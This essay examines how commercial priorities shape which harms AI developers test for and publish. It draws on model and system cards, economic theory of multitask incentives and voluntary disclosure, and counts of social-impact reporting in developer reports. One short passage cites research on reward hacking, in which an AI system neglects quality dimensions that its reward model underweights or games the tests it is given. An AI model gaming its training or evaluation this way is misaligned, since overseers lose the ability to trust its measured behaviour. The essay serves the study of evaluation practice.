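# How commercial priorities shape which criteria count in AI safety evaluations

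## Safety evaluations, the people who set them, and what it means for a criterion to count

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system causes or enables harm. Developers, the companies that build AI models, run these tests before they release a model. Academic researchers, government institutes and hired auditors run them too, and the results inform decisions about release, purchase and regulation. Every evaluation covers some harms and leaves out others, and someone chooses which. A criterion is a single dimension on which testers judge a system, such as bias against a group of people, help with building weapons, or over-refusal, which is a model's refusal of harmless requests. In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, so the company that chooses the criteria also sells the model. A third-party evaluation, run by someone outside the developer, reduces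 this conflict of interest but does not always remove it, because the outsider may depend on the developer for access or payment.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the language model in March 2023, describes two kinds of safety evaluation. In one, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to draw out hate speech and advice on self-harm or illegal acts. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers then marked which answers contained the unwanted material, so that OpenAI could compare the rate between versions of the model. In the other, more than 50 outside experts from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and fairness research took part in red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm. They mostly described failures rather than scoring them.

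### The documents

Most of what the public knows about such tests comes from model cards and system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that a developer publishes with a trained model. By then, researchers had found serious biases in commercial face-recognition software, but only after companies had put it to use. The proposed card lists the model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data, the performance measures and the decision thresholds. Its main requirement is that developers break results down by group, such as age, gender or skin type, and by combinations of groups.

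System cards came from Meta. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, wanted an overview of how the parts of a product interact and how each uses data. According to the company's announcement, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. The pilot explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks their feed. OpenAI took over the name, crediting the earlier work in footnotes to the GPT-4 card and the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, but the GPT-4 card mainly describes risks and the measures against them. In this sense, now the usual one, a system card is the developer's published report on a whole product, with its safety tests and known limits.

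Neither format obliges a developer to test for any particular harm. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to adapt the model card's sections, and added that the card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the model card predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety results. Related formats include datasheets for datasets, FactSheets for AI services, and BenchmarkCards for standard tests.

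Procurement rubrics, audits and safety frameworks also matter for commercial influence. A procurement rubric is the list of criteria, often weighted, that a buyer uses to score competing vendors. A vendor can lose a contract by doing badly on a heavily weighted criterion, but may lose nothing by leaving a harm out of its model card. An audit examines a system, or the company behind it, against stated questions or standards. The client or the law sets the audit's scope, which is the questions, systems and data the auditor may or must examine. If the scope is narrow, a harmful system can receive a clean report. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way for evaluators to report their process, so that readers can judge how much a result supports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it does when a model reaches them.

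### Four levels at which a criterion can count

A criterion can count in a company at four levels: someone raises it, someone measures it, the company publishes the result, or a bad result stops or delays the release. At the fourth level, the criterion is release-blocking. For example, bias in a hiring tool, which ranks job applicants so that a recruiter reads only the top of the list, is release-blocking if a bad result on a bias test would stop or delay the tool's release.

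Raising the matter is easy. A designer who has watched recruiters use the tool might do it, or a customer's lawyer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how company staff work on fairness, privacy, safety and related aims. In the earlier studies, developers often found bias by chance or discussed it informally. Even a formal requirement may not lead to testing. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination law applies, the review describes companies that listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. Studies published since 2023 report more established procedures, some with dedicated testing pipelines.

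Testers must make choices that look technical, such as which groups to compare, which measure to use, and how large a gap counts as failure. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, but they missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

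A hiring tool can pass a test in the same way. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool shortlists 30 of the Black women and 50 people from each of the other groups. It shortlists 40% of the women and 50% of the men, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio for Black and white applicants is also 0.8. If the company counts only ratios below 0.8 as failures, the tool passes on both gender and race, even though the ratio between Black women and white men is 0.6. If the company had set the threshold at 0.85, the tool would have failed on both.

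The choice of measure has similar effects. Disparate impact compares the share of each group that a tool selects, while equal opportunity compares the share of qualified people in each group that it selects. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners who want to use fairness software often do not understand the difference, so a flattering choice of measure may not be deliberate.

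Suppose the vendor has found the 0.6. It can publish that figure in its model card, publish only the two ratios of 0.8, or say only that it checks for bias. Publishing only the 0.8s would be selective disclosure, which means reporting favourable results and omitting others. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) coded 186 developer reports for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and gave one point out of a possible three for a bare statement that a check was done.

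Bias blocks the release only if the vendor holds the tool back until the 0.6 figure improves. A vendor can publish a bias result and still release the tool. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that both an early version and the version it launched "continue to reinforce social biases and worldviews". OpenAI considered bias important enough to test for and disclose, but the bias it found did not stop the release.

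A criterion does not always reach the levels in order. A lawyer can delay a release over privacy before anyone has measured the risk, and a company can measure a harm for years without publishing the results. Testers may raise a concern for which the company has no formal measure, as some did before OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Outsiders mostly see what companies publish, so they usually can't tell an unpublished result from a test nobody ran.

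### Who has a say, and how

Several departments act on an evaluation, and they want different things from it. Product managers want to ship something people will use, on schedule. They have the most direct control over time and money, and they can press for a threshold that the current version already meets. Deng and colleagues found that staff who test for fairness or privacy often work within timelines and budgets set by product or model teams, which leaves time only for a superficial check. They also found that leadership pushes back when the work costs money or would delay a launch. The evidence is mostly interviews, often with people who have reason to think their work is underfunded, but it is consistent. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that such work gets low priority.

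Product managers describe their own power as more limited. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. The interviewees saw themselves as guardrails, people who uphold standards that leadership has set. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers, who decide whether an ethical concern gets attention. One interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, which an individual can do with little effort, while 30% had tested for bias and 14% had done red teaming or other adversarial testing. The odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI, but the policy may not be the cause, since companies that care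 about safety may well both write policies and run tests. Only a fifth of the respondents worked in IT, so the figures probably reflect deployers, the organisations that put a model to use in a product or service, more than firms like OpenAI.

Legal staff typically want to comply with the law and avoid creating evidence for a future lawsuit. They influence evaluations by editing the wording and deciding whether results can be published, and sometimes earlier, by controlling access to data. Rules on collecting demographic information can leave the hiring-tool vendor with no record of applicants' race, so it cannot compute even the 0.8 ratio. But legal risk also gets tests funded. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners repeatedly said that they win support for their work by pointing to regulatory risk.

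Sales staff want figures that answer customers' questions and compare well with competitors' figures. They influence the choice of test by passing those questions to the product team. Policy and communications staff deal with governments and the press, and they usually exert influence through wording and emphasis. One interviewee at a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate.

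The specialists who run the tests have to work around commercial priorities. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), a study of 23 practitioners at 17 companies, describes a tactic it calls piggybacking, in which staff attach fairness work to something the company already requires, such as a privacy assessment. They then measure fairness on the terms of the older requirement.

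Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate even when a company explains its choices. OpenAI chose the areas for GPT-4's expert testing based partly on risks seen in earlier systems and partly on growing user interest. Growing use is a commercial signal and also a fair guide to where harm will occur. OpenAI also acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

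### What an omission can mean

If the hiring tool's model card contains no bias result, the vendor may have left it out to protect sales. There are at least five other possible explanations, and each leaves somewhat different evidence.

One explanation for a missing result is that no valid test existed. Several people whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said this of most social harms, and the researchers accept it for privacy and for the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. This explanation is weaker if an outside group tested the same model for the same harm at the time, or if the company itself used to report the result. Developers reported energy use and carbon emissions fairly regularly until 2023 and much less since, so a lack of methods cannot be the main reason for the decline. The actual reason is still unclear. One interviewee blamed companies' fear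 of looking bad on a touchy subject, while another mentioned data-centre operators who will not disclose where their machines are, which makes emissions hard to calculate.

Cost, including the cost of skilled people, is a second possible reason for omitting tests. More than 120 of the studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that even staff assigned to this work lacked expertise or training. If cost is the reason, developers should omit expensive tests more often than cheap ones, and small firms should omit more tests than rich ones. A wealthy developer that publishes costly capability results but skips an inexpensive bias test does not fit this pattern.

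Publishing can also be dangerous. Meta warned that too much detail about a system could help attackers reverse-engineer it. This is a strong reason to withhold a model's instructions for making a weapon, but a poor reason to withhold the share of women on a shortlist. A developer with a real security concern can usually publish a summary score or show a regulator the full result in confidence.

Alternatively, the company may honestly have judged the harm to be small. Nobody expects a hiring-tool vendor to test for advice on nerve agents. This reading is more plausible if the company wrote down its judgement before it had any results and applies it in the same way to its other products, and less plausible if the judgement first appears after a bad result.

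The model card template may itself lead developers to overlook some criteria. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared 26 sets of guidelines with ten published model cards and found that the cards focus on capability and reliability and neglect fairness, explainability and user autonomy. They suspect the original template, which put a vaguely defined ethics section near the end. Ten cards is a small sample, but their explanation is testable. If it is right, a better template should lead developers to report the missing results.

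The best evidence for a commercial motive over these other explanations would be internal records showing that managers knew a result and then dropped it, or a pattern in which unpublished results are worse than published ones. A change in reporting that follows a change in customers or in the law would be weaker evidence. Outsiders can seldom check whether unpublished results are worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results, on capability as well as safety, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standardised test). Commercial motive and the other explanations can also be true together. If no customer asks about a harm, no company pays to develop a test for it, and a developer can then say sincerely that no valid test exists.

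Commercial interest also adds criteria to evaluations. Toxic output, such as hate speech, gets more consistent attention than other social harms, and one interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that this is because companies fear for their reputations and already treat toxicity as a corporate risk. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support inside some firms once customers asked for it. The hiring tool's customer is the employer, who may face a discrimination suit and therefore has reason to ask for a bias test. Rejected applicants aren't customers, so if the tool marks people down for a gap in their employment, and the law where they live allows it, nobody involved in the sale has much reason to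 ask how often that happens.

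## What economic theory predicts about measured, disclosed and omitted criteria

The hiring-tool vendor has to divide its effort between measured and unmeasured harms, and then decide which results to publish. Economists modelled both decisions long before language models existed. Readers can check the predictions of those economic models against developers' published documents, and can also use the models to judge when an omission is probably innocent.

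### Effort follows measurement

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an agent who performs several tasks for a principal, the person or firm that pays for the work. The principal can measure some of the tasks better than others. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be better than pay based on test scores, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who improved her rating by giving her class the answers to a statewide test.

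Suppose a developer can work on two harms. The press and customers see its results on toxic output, so each unit of effort there brings it a gain of 1. Nobody measures how its hiring tool treats people with gaps in their employment, so effort there brings only the satisfaction of having done right by them, worth 0.2 per unit. If e1 is effort on the measured harm and e2 is effort on the unmeasured one, and the cost is (e1 + e2)²/2, the developer maximises

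e1 + 0.2e2 − (e1 + e2)²/2.

The cost depends only on total effort, so moving one unit of effort from the unmeasured harm to the measured one gains the developer 0.8 at no extra cost. The developer therefore works only on the measured harm, adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings, at e1 = 1 and e2 = 0. It does care about the unmeasured harm, and would have put in 0.2 if that had been the only one to work on.

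This all-or-nothing result assumes that the two efforts are perfect substitutes, as when the same engineers must do both jobs in the same week. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow tasks to compete only partly, or to help each other. A simple version of their general case replaces the cost with (e1² + e2²)/2 + s × e1 × e2, where s measures how strongly the efforts compete and s = 1 gives the original cost. Effort on the unmeasured harm is then (0.2 − s)/(1 − s²) if s is below 0.2, and zero otherwise. With separate teams and budgets (s = 0), the developer puts an effort of 1 into the measured harm and 0.2 into the unmeasured one. With mild competition (s = 0.1), effort on the unmeasured harm falls to about 0.1. If the tasks help each other, s is negative, as when a vendor that has collected good applicant records for a bias test can use them to study employment gaps with less work. At s = −0.5,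 effort on the unmeasured harm rises to 0.93.

The same formula gives effort on the unmeasured harm when the reward for the measured one doubles, perhaps because a large customer starts asking about it. At s = 0.1, that effort falls from 0.1 to zero. At s = 0 it stays at 0.2, and at s = −0.5 it rises from 0.93 to 1.6. A new benchmark or customer question can therefore reduce or increase effort on the harms it doesn't cover. Deng and colleagues found that fairness and privacy staff work within product teams' timelines and budgets, which suggests that competition between harms for effort is common.

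Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best reward for the measured task equals the value of that task, minus the value of the unmeasured task multiplied by the rate at which effort on one displaces effort on the other. The principal should reduce this reward further if the measurement is noisy. If the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best reward is zero. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

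No one can apply that remedy to AI developers, because customers, journalists and regulators each reward what they can see, and none of them can stop the others from doing so. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend a remedy that is easier to use, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. In an AI company, that would mean a separate team for poorly measured harms that keeps its staff and budget regardless of the launch schedule.

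Recent work applies the multitask model to the AI system rather than the company. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a procedure for comparing how much each dimension of quality matters to the principal with its weight in the reward model, the program that scores a system's answers during training. The system may neglect dimensions that have too little weight. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) also treats the AI system as the party that may game the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) is more relevant to the developer's choice of criteria because it models a benchmark's validity as declining over time. A developer may keep reporting a familiar score after it has stopped distinguishing between models.

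### Why silence should not last, and why it does

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but can stay silent. A rational buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

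The argument also applies to safety results. Suppose that developers' scores on a test for some harm are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that everyone knows every developer has run the test. If none of them publish, buyers assume each developer scored the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The remaining developers average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, nobody would need a law to make developers publish their results.

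Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several facts about a product, but noted that it depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A short model card that gives only a developer's best results need not mislead readers who make the same assumption, but it will mislead others.

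Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate one answer, which is that a firm cannot prove it has no information. A firm with bad news can therefore pass for a firm with no news.

Suppose that 50 of 100 developers ran the test and that outsiders cannot tell which. A developer with a result publishes it if it is better than t, the average quality that outsiders expect of a silent developer. The silent group contains the 50 that never tested, who average 0.5, and those of the other 50 that scored below t, who average t/2. Outsiders' expectation is correct if

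t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t).

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.41. Of the 50 that tested, about 21 fall below the cutoff and don't publish their results. Those results average 0.21, while the published ones average 0.71.

If 90 of the 100 developers ran the test, the cutoff would fall to about 0.24. The number hiding a bad result would hardly change, at 22, but only 10 developers would be silent because they hadn't run the test. The share of silent developers hiding a bad result would rise from 29% to 68%. A missing result is therefore weak evidence of concealment when few developers run the test, and much stronger evidence when nearly all do.

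Disclosure costs, such as outside verification, lawsuits and help to competitors, are a second reason for silence. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines a fixed disclosure cost with outsiders' uncertainty about who has tested. The table applies it to 100 developers, with a cost of either zero or 0.1 on the same scale as quality.

| Developers that ran the test | Cutoff, no cost | Silent developers (of which hiding a result) | Cutoff, cost of 0.1 | Silent developers (of which hiding a result) |
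|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 71 (21) | 0.52 | 76 (26) |
| 90 | 0.24 | 32 (22) | 0.35 | 42 (32) |
| 100, and outsiders know it | 0 | 0 (0) | 0.20 | 20 (20) |

With a disclosure cost, one developer in five stays silent even when everyone knows that all have tested. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that costs do not always produce silence. If very bad outcomes are common enough, buyers fear the worst from a silent firm, and firms pay the cost to reassure them. This may favour disclosure about catastrophic harms. Costs also differ between firms in ways outsiders cannot see, which helps explain why companies in Bertomeu and colleagues' sample of earnings forecasts published a good deal of bad news. A developer may therefore publish an unflattering result for commercial reasons.

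In these calculations the number of developers that test is fixed. In Polinsky and Shavell's (2010) *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, firms instead decide whether to pay for a test. When disclosure is voluntary, firms have more reason to test, because they can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. A law that forces them to publish whatever they find weakens this incentive, so they test less. Polinsky and Shavell show that either regime can be better for society.

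### Liability and rivals

A company's lawyers may worry more about having a bad result on file than about publishing it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers without a legal duty to document dangers have an incentive to suppress written evidence of them, since a court may later read an engineer's email. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, firms have suppressed the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from liability for what it reports.

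By contrast, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both views may be right about different firms, since a thorough record helps a company that acted on its findings and hurts one that ignored them.

Punishing concealment does not reliably end it. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), Dye finds that a seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding rise. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller stays silent. In *No news is good news* (2016), Marinovic and Varas find that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news reduces the disclosure of good news. If lawsuits lead firms with bad news to disclose it, silence looks less suspicious, and firms with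 good news have less need to publish it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers do not care about disclosure under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, because they are always compensated.

Competition can also discourage disclosure. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes, defenders can prepare, for instance by patching software. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this response, so it publishes less often.

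A numerical example based on Ding's formulas shows the effect. Suppose that advanced laboratories account for 60% of dangerous findings, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to come from one of them. Any laboratory gains 1 from publishing, but if the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a report is spread evenly between 0 and 5. Advanced laboratories then publish 10% of their findings and the others 15%, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If a subsidy doubles the value of publishing, both publication rates double, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Because there are also twice as many warnings, it speeds up four times as often. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so an observer who looked only at the published reports would see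 no sign of the faster race.

Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding's economic model leaves out the possibility that a warning also serves as marketing, because it assumes that a warning certifies only the hazard. Anthropic also published summaries of Mythos Preview's benchmark results. For a company that sells capability, a dangerous-capability result can advertise the product as well as disclose a risk, whereas a bias result has no such marketing benefit.

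### Where the assumptions fit badly

In the disclosure models, a vendor that stays silent loses money because buyers become suspicious and pay less for its product. Employers who do not care how the hiring tool treats employment gaps will pay the same whatever the vendor publishes, so a trivial disclosure cost is enough to keep it silent, even if it has nothing to hide. The models therefore easily explain why vendors omit harms to people who are not customers, and any pressure to disclose those harms has to come from regulators, journalists or staff.

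Grossman's seller cannot misstate the number of apples, and anyone can count them. Safety results are harder to check and depend on the developer's choices. The vendor in the earlier example could truthfully publish two ratios of 0.8 and leave out the 0.6. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose, and find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. An outside auditor could verify more, but experiments suggest that auditors are more lenient when the firm they audit chooses and pays them.

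Real readers are also less suspicious than the buyers in Grossman's model. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which reports a market experiment on AI quality, notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of bad products often omit voluntary nutrition labels that makers of good products use. But the economic models also understate the pressure on developers to disclose. Grossman assumes that seller and buyer never meet again, while a large AI developer releases several models a year, so a reader who compares successive system cards can notice that a result has disappeared.

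The multitask model treats the company as one agent with a single pool of effort. A rich developer can hire more testers, so testing for one harm takes less effort away from the others, but hiring does not add weeks before a launch. Its staff also disagree about which harms matter, so the 0.2 in the example may reflect a few people who care a great deal in a company where most do not.

### Predictions

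Economic theory predicts that safety evaluations will over-represent harms that are easy to measure and harms that threaten a developer's reputation. A focus on easily measured harms does not establish a commercial motive, because an honest developer would also omit harms it had no valid way to test. A better test is to compare harms that are equally easy to measure but attract different amounts of publicity. If developers report the more and less publicized harms equally often, the commercial explanation is weaker.

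Theory predicts that developers will withhold less when the law requires a test and outsiders know they have run it. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has the information. Requiring disclosure without requiring the test should work less well, and by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning could reduce testing. The effect should also be limited to what the required test covers. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke.

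One option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would test this prediction. A developer that hosts outside evaluators could block publication of their findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment would still be public. If readers reason as Dye assumes, developers with good findings will rarely block publication, and readers will suspect bad findings when a developer does. They would also suspect developers that have real security reasons for secrecy.

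Theory predicts that developers will provide evidence when buyers demand it, because they would otherwise lose the sale. The finding that firms selling to businesses disclose more is consistent with this, though such firms may differ in other ways. A demand should have the most effect when the buyer can reject a vendor that does not answer, and little effect when every vendor refuses and the buyer needs the product anyway. Theory also predicts that developers will provide only what buyers ask for. An employer that asks for a pass on a bias test will probably receive a pass rather than the underlying ratios, and if the same few people do all the vendor's testing, they will put off the work on employment gaps.

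## Counts of what model cards and system cards report

Researchers can check the predictions of economic theory by reading many published documents and recording what each one reports about each harm. Such a count can show whether leaving out a harm is normal or unusual, but not why a result is missing. It also usually can't show whether a published test was any good.

### Social impacts in 186 developer reports

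Reuel and colleagues coded 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards (web pages that rank models by score) from people outside the developer. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven social impacts. A source scored 0 if it didn't mention the impact, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it described the method well enough for a reader to interpret the result. Sixteen volunteers did the coding. When two of them independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% and were within one point of each other on 96%.

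Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The table shows how many of the 186 release reports contained nothing on each impact, and how many results from outside evaluations the researchers found.

| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (hate speech, violence, cultural offence) | 50% | 1,388 |
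| Financial cost of building and running the model | 54% | 164 |
| Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups or languages | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

Sensitive content ranks first in reports by both developers and outsiders, as theory predicts for a harm that is fairly easy to test and embarrassing to get wrong. Financial cost and energy rank high partly because a developer earned a point on either for stating technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader could estimate it. Labour conditions appear in only 15 of the 186 developer reports (8.06%). Outsiders cannot fill that gap, since only the developer and its contractors know who labelled the data and on what terms.

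Average scores differ widely between companies. Google averaged 1.30 over its 15 release reports, Meta 1.18 over eight, OpenAI 0.74 over 17, Anthropic 0.51 over nine and Mistral 0.32 over 11. xAI scored zero on everything in all three of its reports. Some companies also scored much higher on some topics than on others. Meta scored 2.75 on energy and emissions and zero on labour, while Anthropic scored 1.22 on bias and zero on energy.

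### How much of the gap is real

The difference between 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outside papers makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each harm, so an academic who never tested a model for bias does not appear in the data, while a developer that never did so gets a zero. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers tend to reject papers that do not explain their methods.

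Their tables allow a fairer comparison because they separate blank entries from scored ones. The 186 release reports could have covered seven impacts each, or 1,302 entries in total. Of these, 873 are blank, and the other 429 average about 1.7. When developers do report something, they give roughly a point less detail than outsiders, but blank entries account for more than half of the overall gap. Part of the remaining gap arises because an academic paper on one harm has more room to explain its method than a release report that covers a whole model.

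With blanks included, the release reports average about 0.56. The published figure of 0.77 probably includes results that developers added later, which made up 13% of their entries and tended to be fuller. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it. A blank in a release report therefore does not prove the developer never ran the test. However, many customers have already chosen a model by the time a late result appears.

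Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the year, the type of organisation, its location and whether the model was open. The odds of a higher score were 9 to about 100 times lower for developers than for outsiders on six of the seven impacts; the seventh, labour, had no outside results to compare. The regression does not remove the selection problem, because it still gives developers a zero when they report nothing and has no record of outsiders who report nothing.

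Two other limits affect what the count can show about commercial influence. The volunteers scored how fully a developer described a test, not whether the test was sound. The hiring-tool vendor could earn a 3 for a thorough account of its two ratios of 0.8 without mentioning the 0.6. The count also leaves out tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a company that wrote a hundred pages on them would get no credit. If developers have moved staff from bias testing to weapons testing, as the multitask model would predict when attention shifts, the scores would reflect the reduced work on bias but not the added work on weapons.

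### The decline in bias and environmental reporting

Reuel and colleagues report that developers have disclosed less over time, especially about the environment and bias. Their quarterly figures give the following yearly averages.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Energy and emissions | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
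| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Bias reporting fell by about two fifths, reporting on sensitive content fell much less, and environmental reporting fell the most. Reuel and colleagues date the environmental decline from the third quarter of 2023, but in these averages most of the drop had happened by then, and reporting fell again in 2025. The 2022 environmental average covers only 17 models, so a few releases with full carbon accounts could have raised it considerably.

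The mix of developers also changed, because many companies that report little entered the market after 2022. Comparing a company's newer reports with its older ones avoids this problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for three early models (OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2), but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

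The average for all seven impacts rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025, so the decline was not steady. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while environmental reporting stayed low, at 0.18. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, half as many as in the second, so the increase may reflect which companies happened to release models.

Companies' research papers have similarly moved away from studying bias. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts. Corporate papers increasingly focused on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends)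 and on testing before release, and only the universities still published work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their data, so their result could mean that companies had moved their bias work from papers into system cards. The count by Reuel and colleagues makes that unlikely, because bias reporting was falling in system cards too. Companies may still run bias tests without publishing the results, which neither study could detect.

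Strauss and colleagues also searched for work on the risks of models in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and copyright violations. Only 4% of the corporate papers covered any of these. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down such problems. But the share was only 6% for universities, which don't sell the models. Academics rarely see records of how people use a commercial product, which may explain their low figure. Companies have those records, so a lack of data cannot explain theirs.

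### One number for all of bias

Developers that still report on bias often report only one score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that accuracy on one benchmark, BBQ, is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. BBQ consists of short stories about people from different social groups, each followed by a question. For example, a story might mention an older and a younger colleague, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the new software. Some stories contain the answer, but when one does not, the model should answer that it cannot tell instead of relying on the stereotype. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

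Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, probably because many BBQ questions also test careful reading. A developer that improves its model's reasoning can therefore expect a better "bias" score without working on bias. However, more capable models may also really be less prone to the stereotypes in the questions.

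Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. A developer that runs five bias tests may therefore find that its model beats a competitor's on one and loses on another, and can choose which result to publish. Desai and colleagues did not study why developers choose BBQ, but there are ordinary reasons to use it. It is free and familiar, a computer can score it, and new results are easy to compare with older ones. These qualities are also useful to a sales team. Reuel and colleagues give a BBQ percentage reported on its own 2 points out of 3, so even their low average scores for bias may overstate how much readers learn about it.

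### Companies that sell to businesses disclose more

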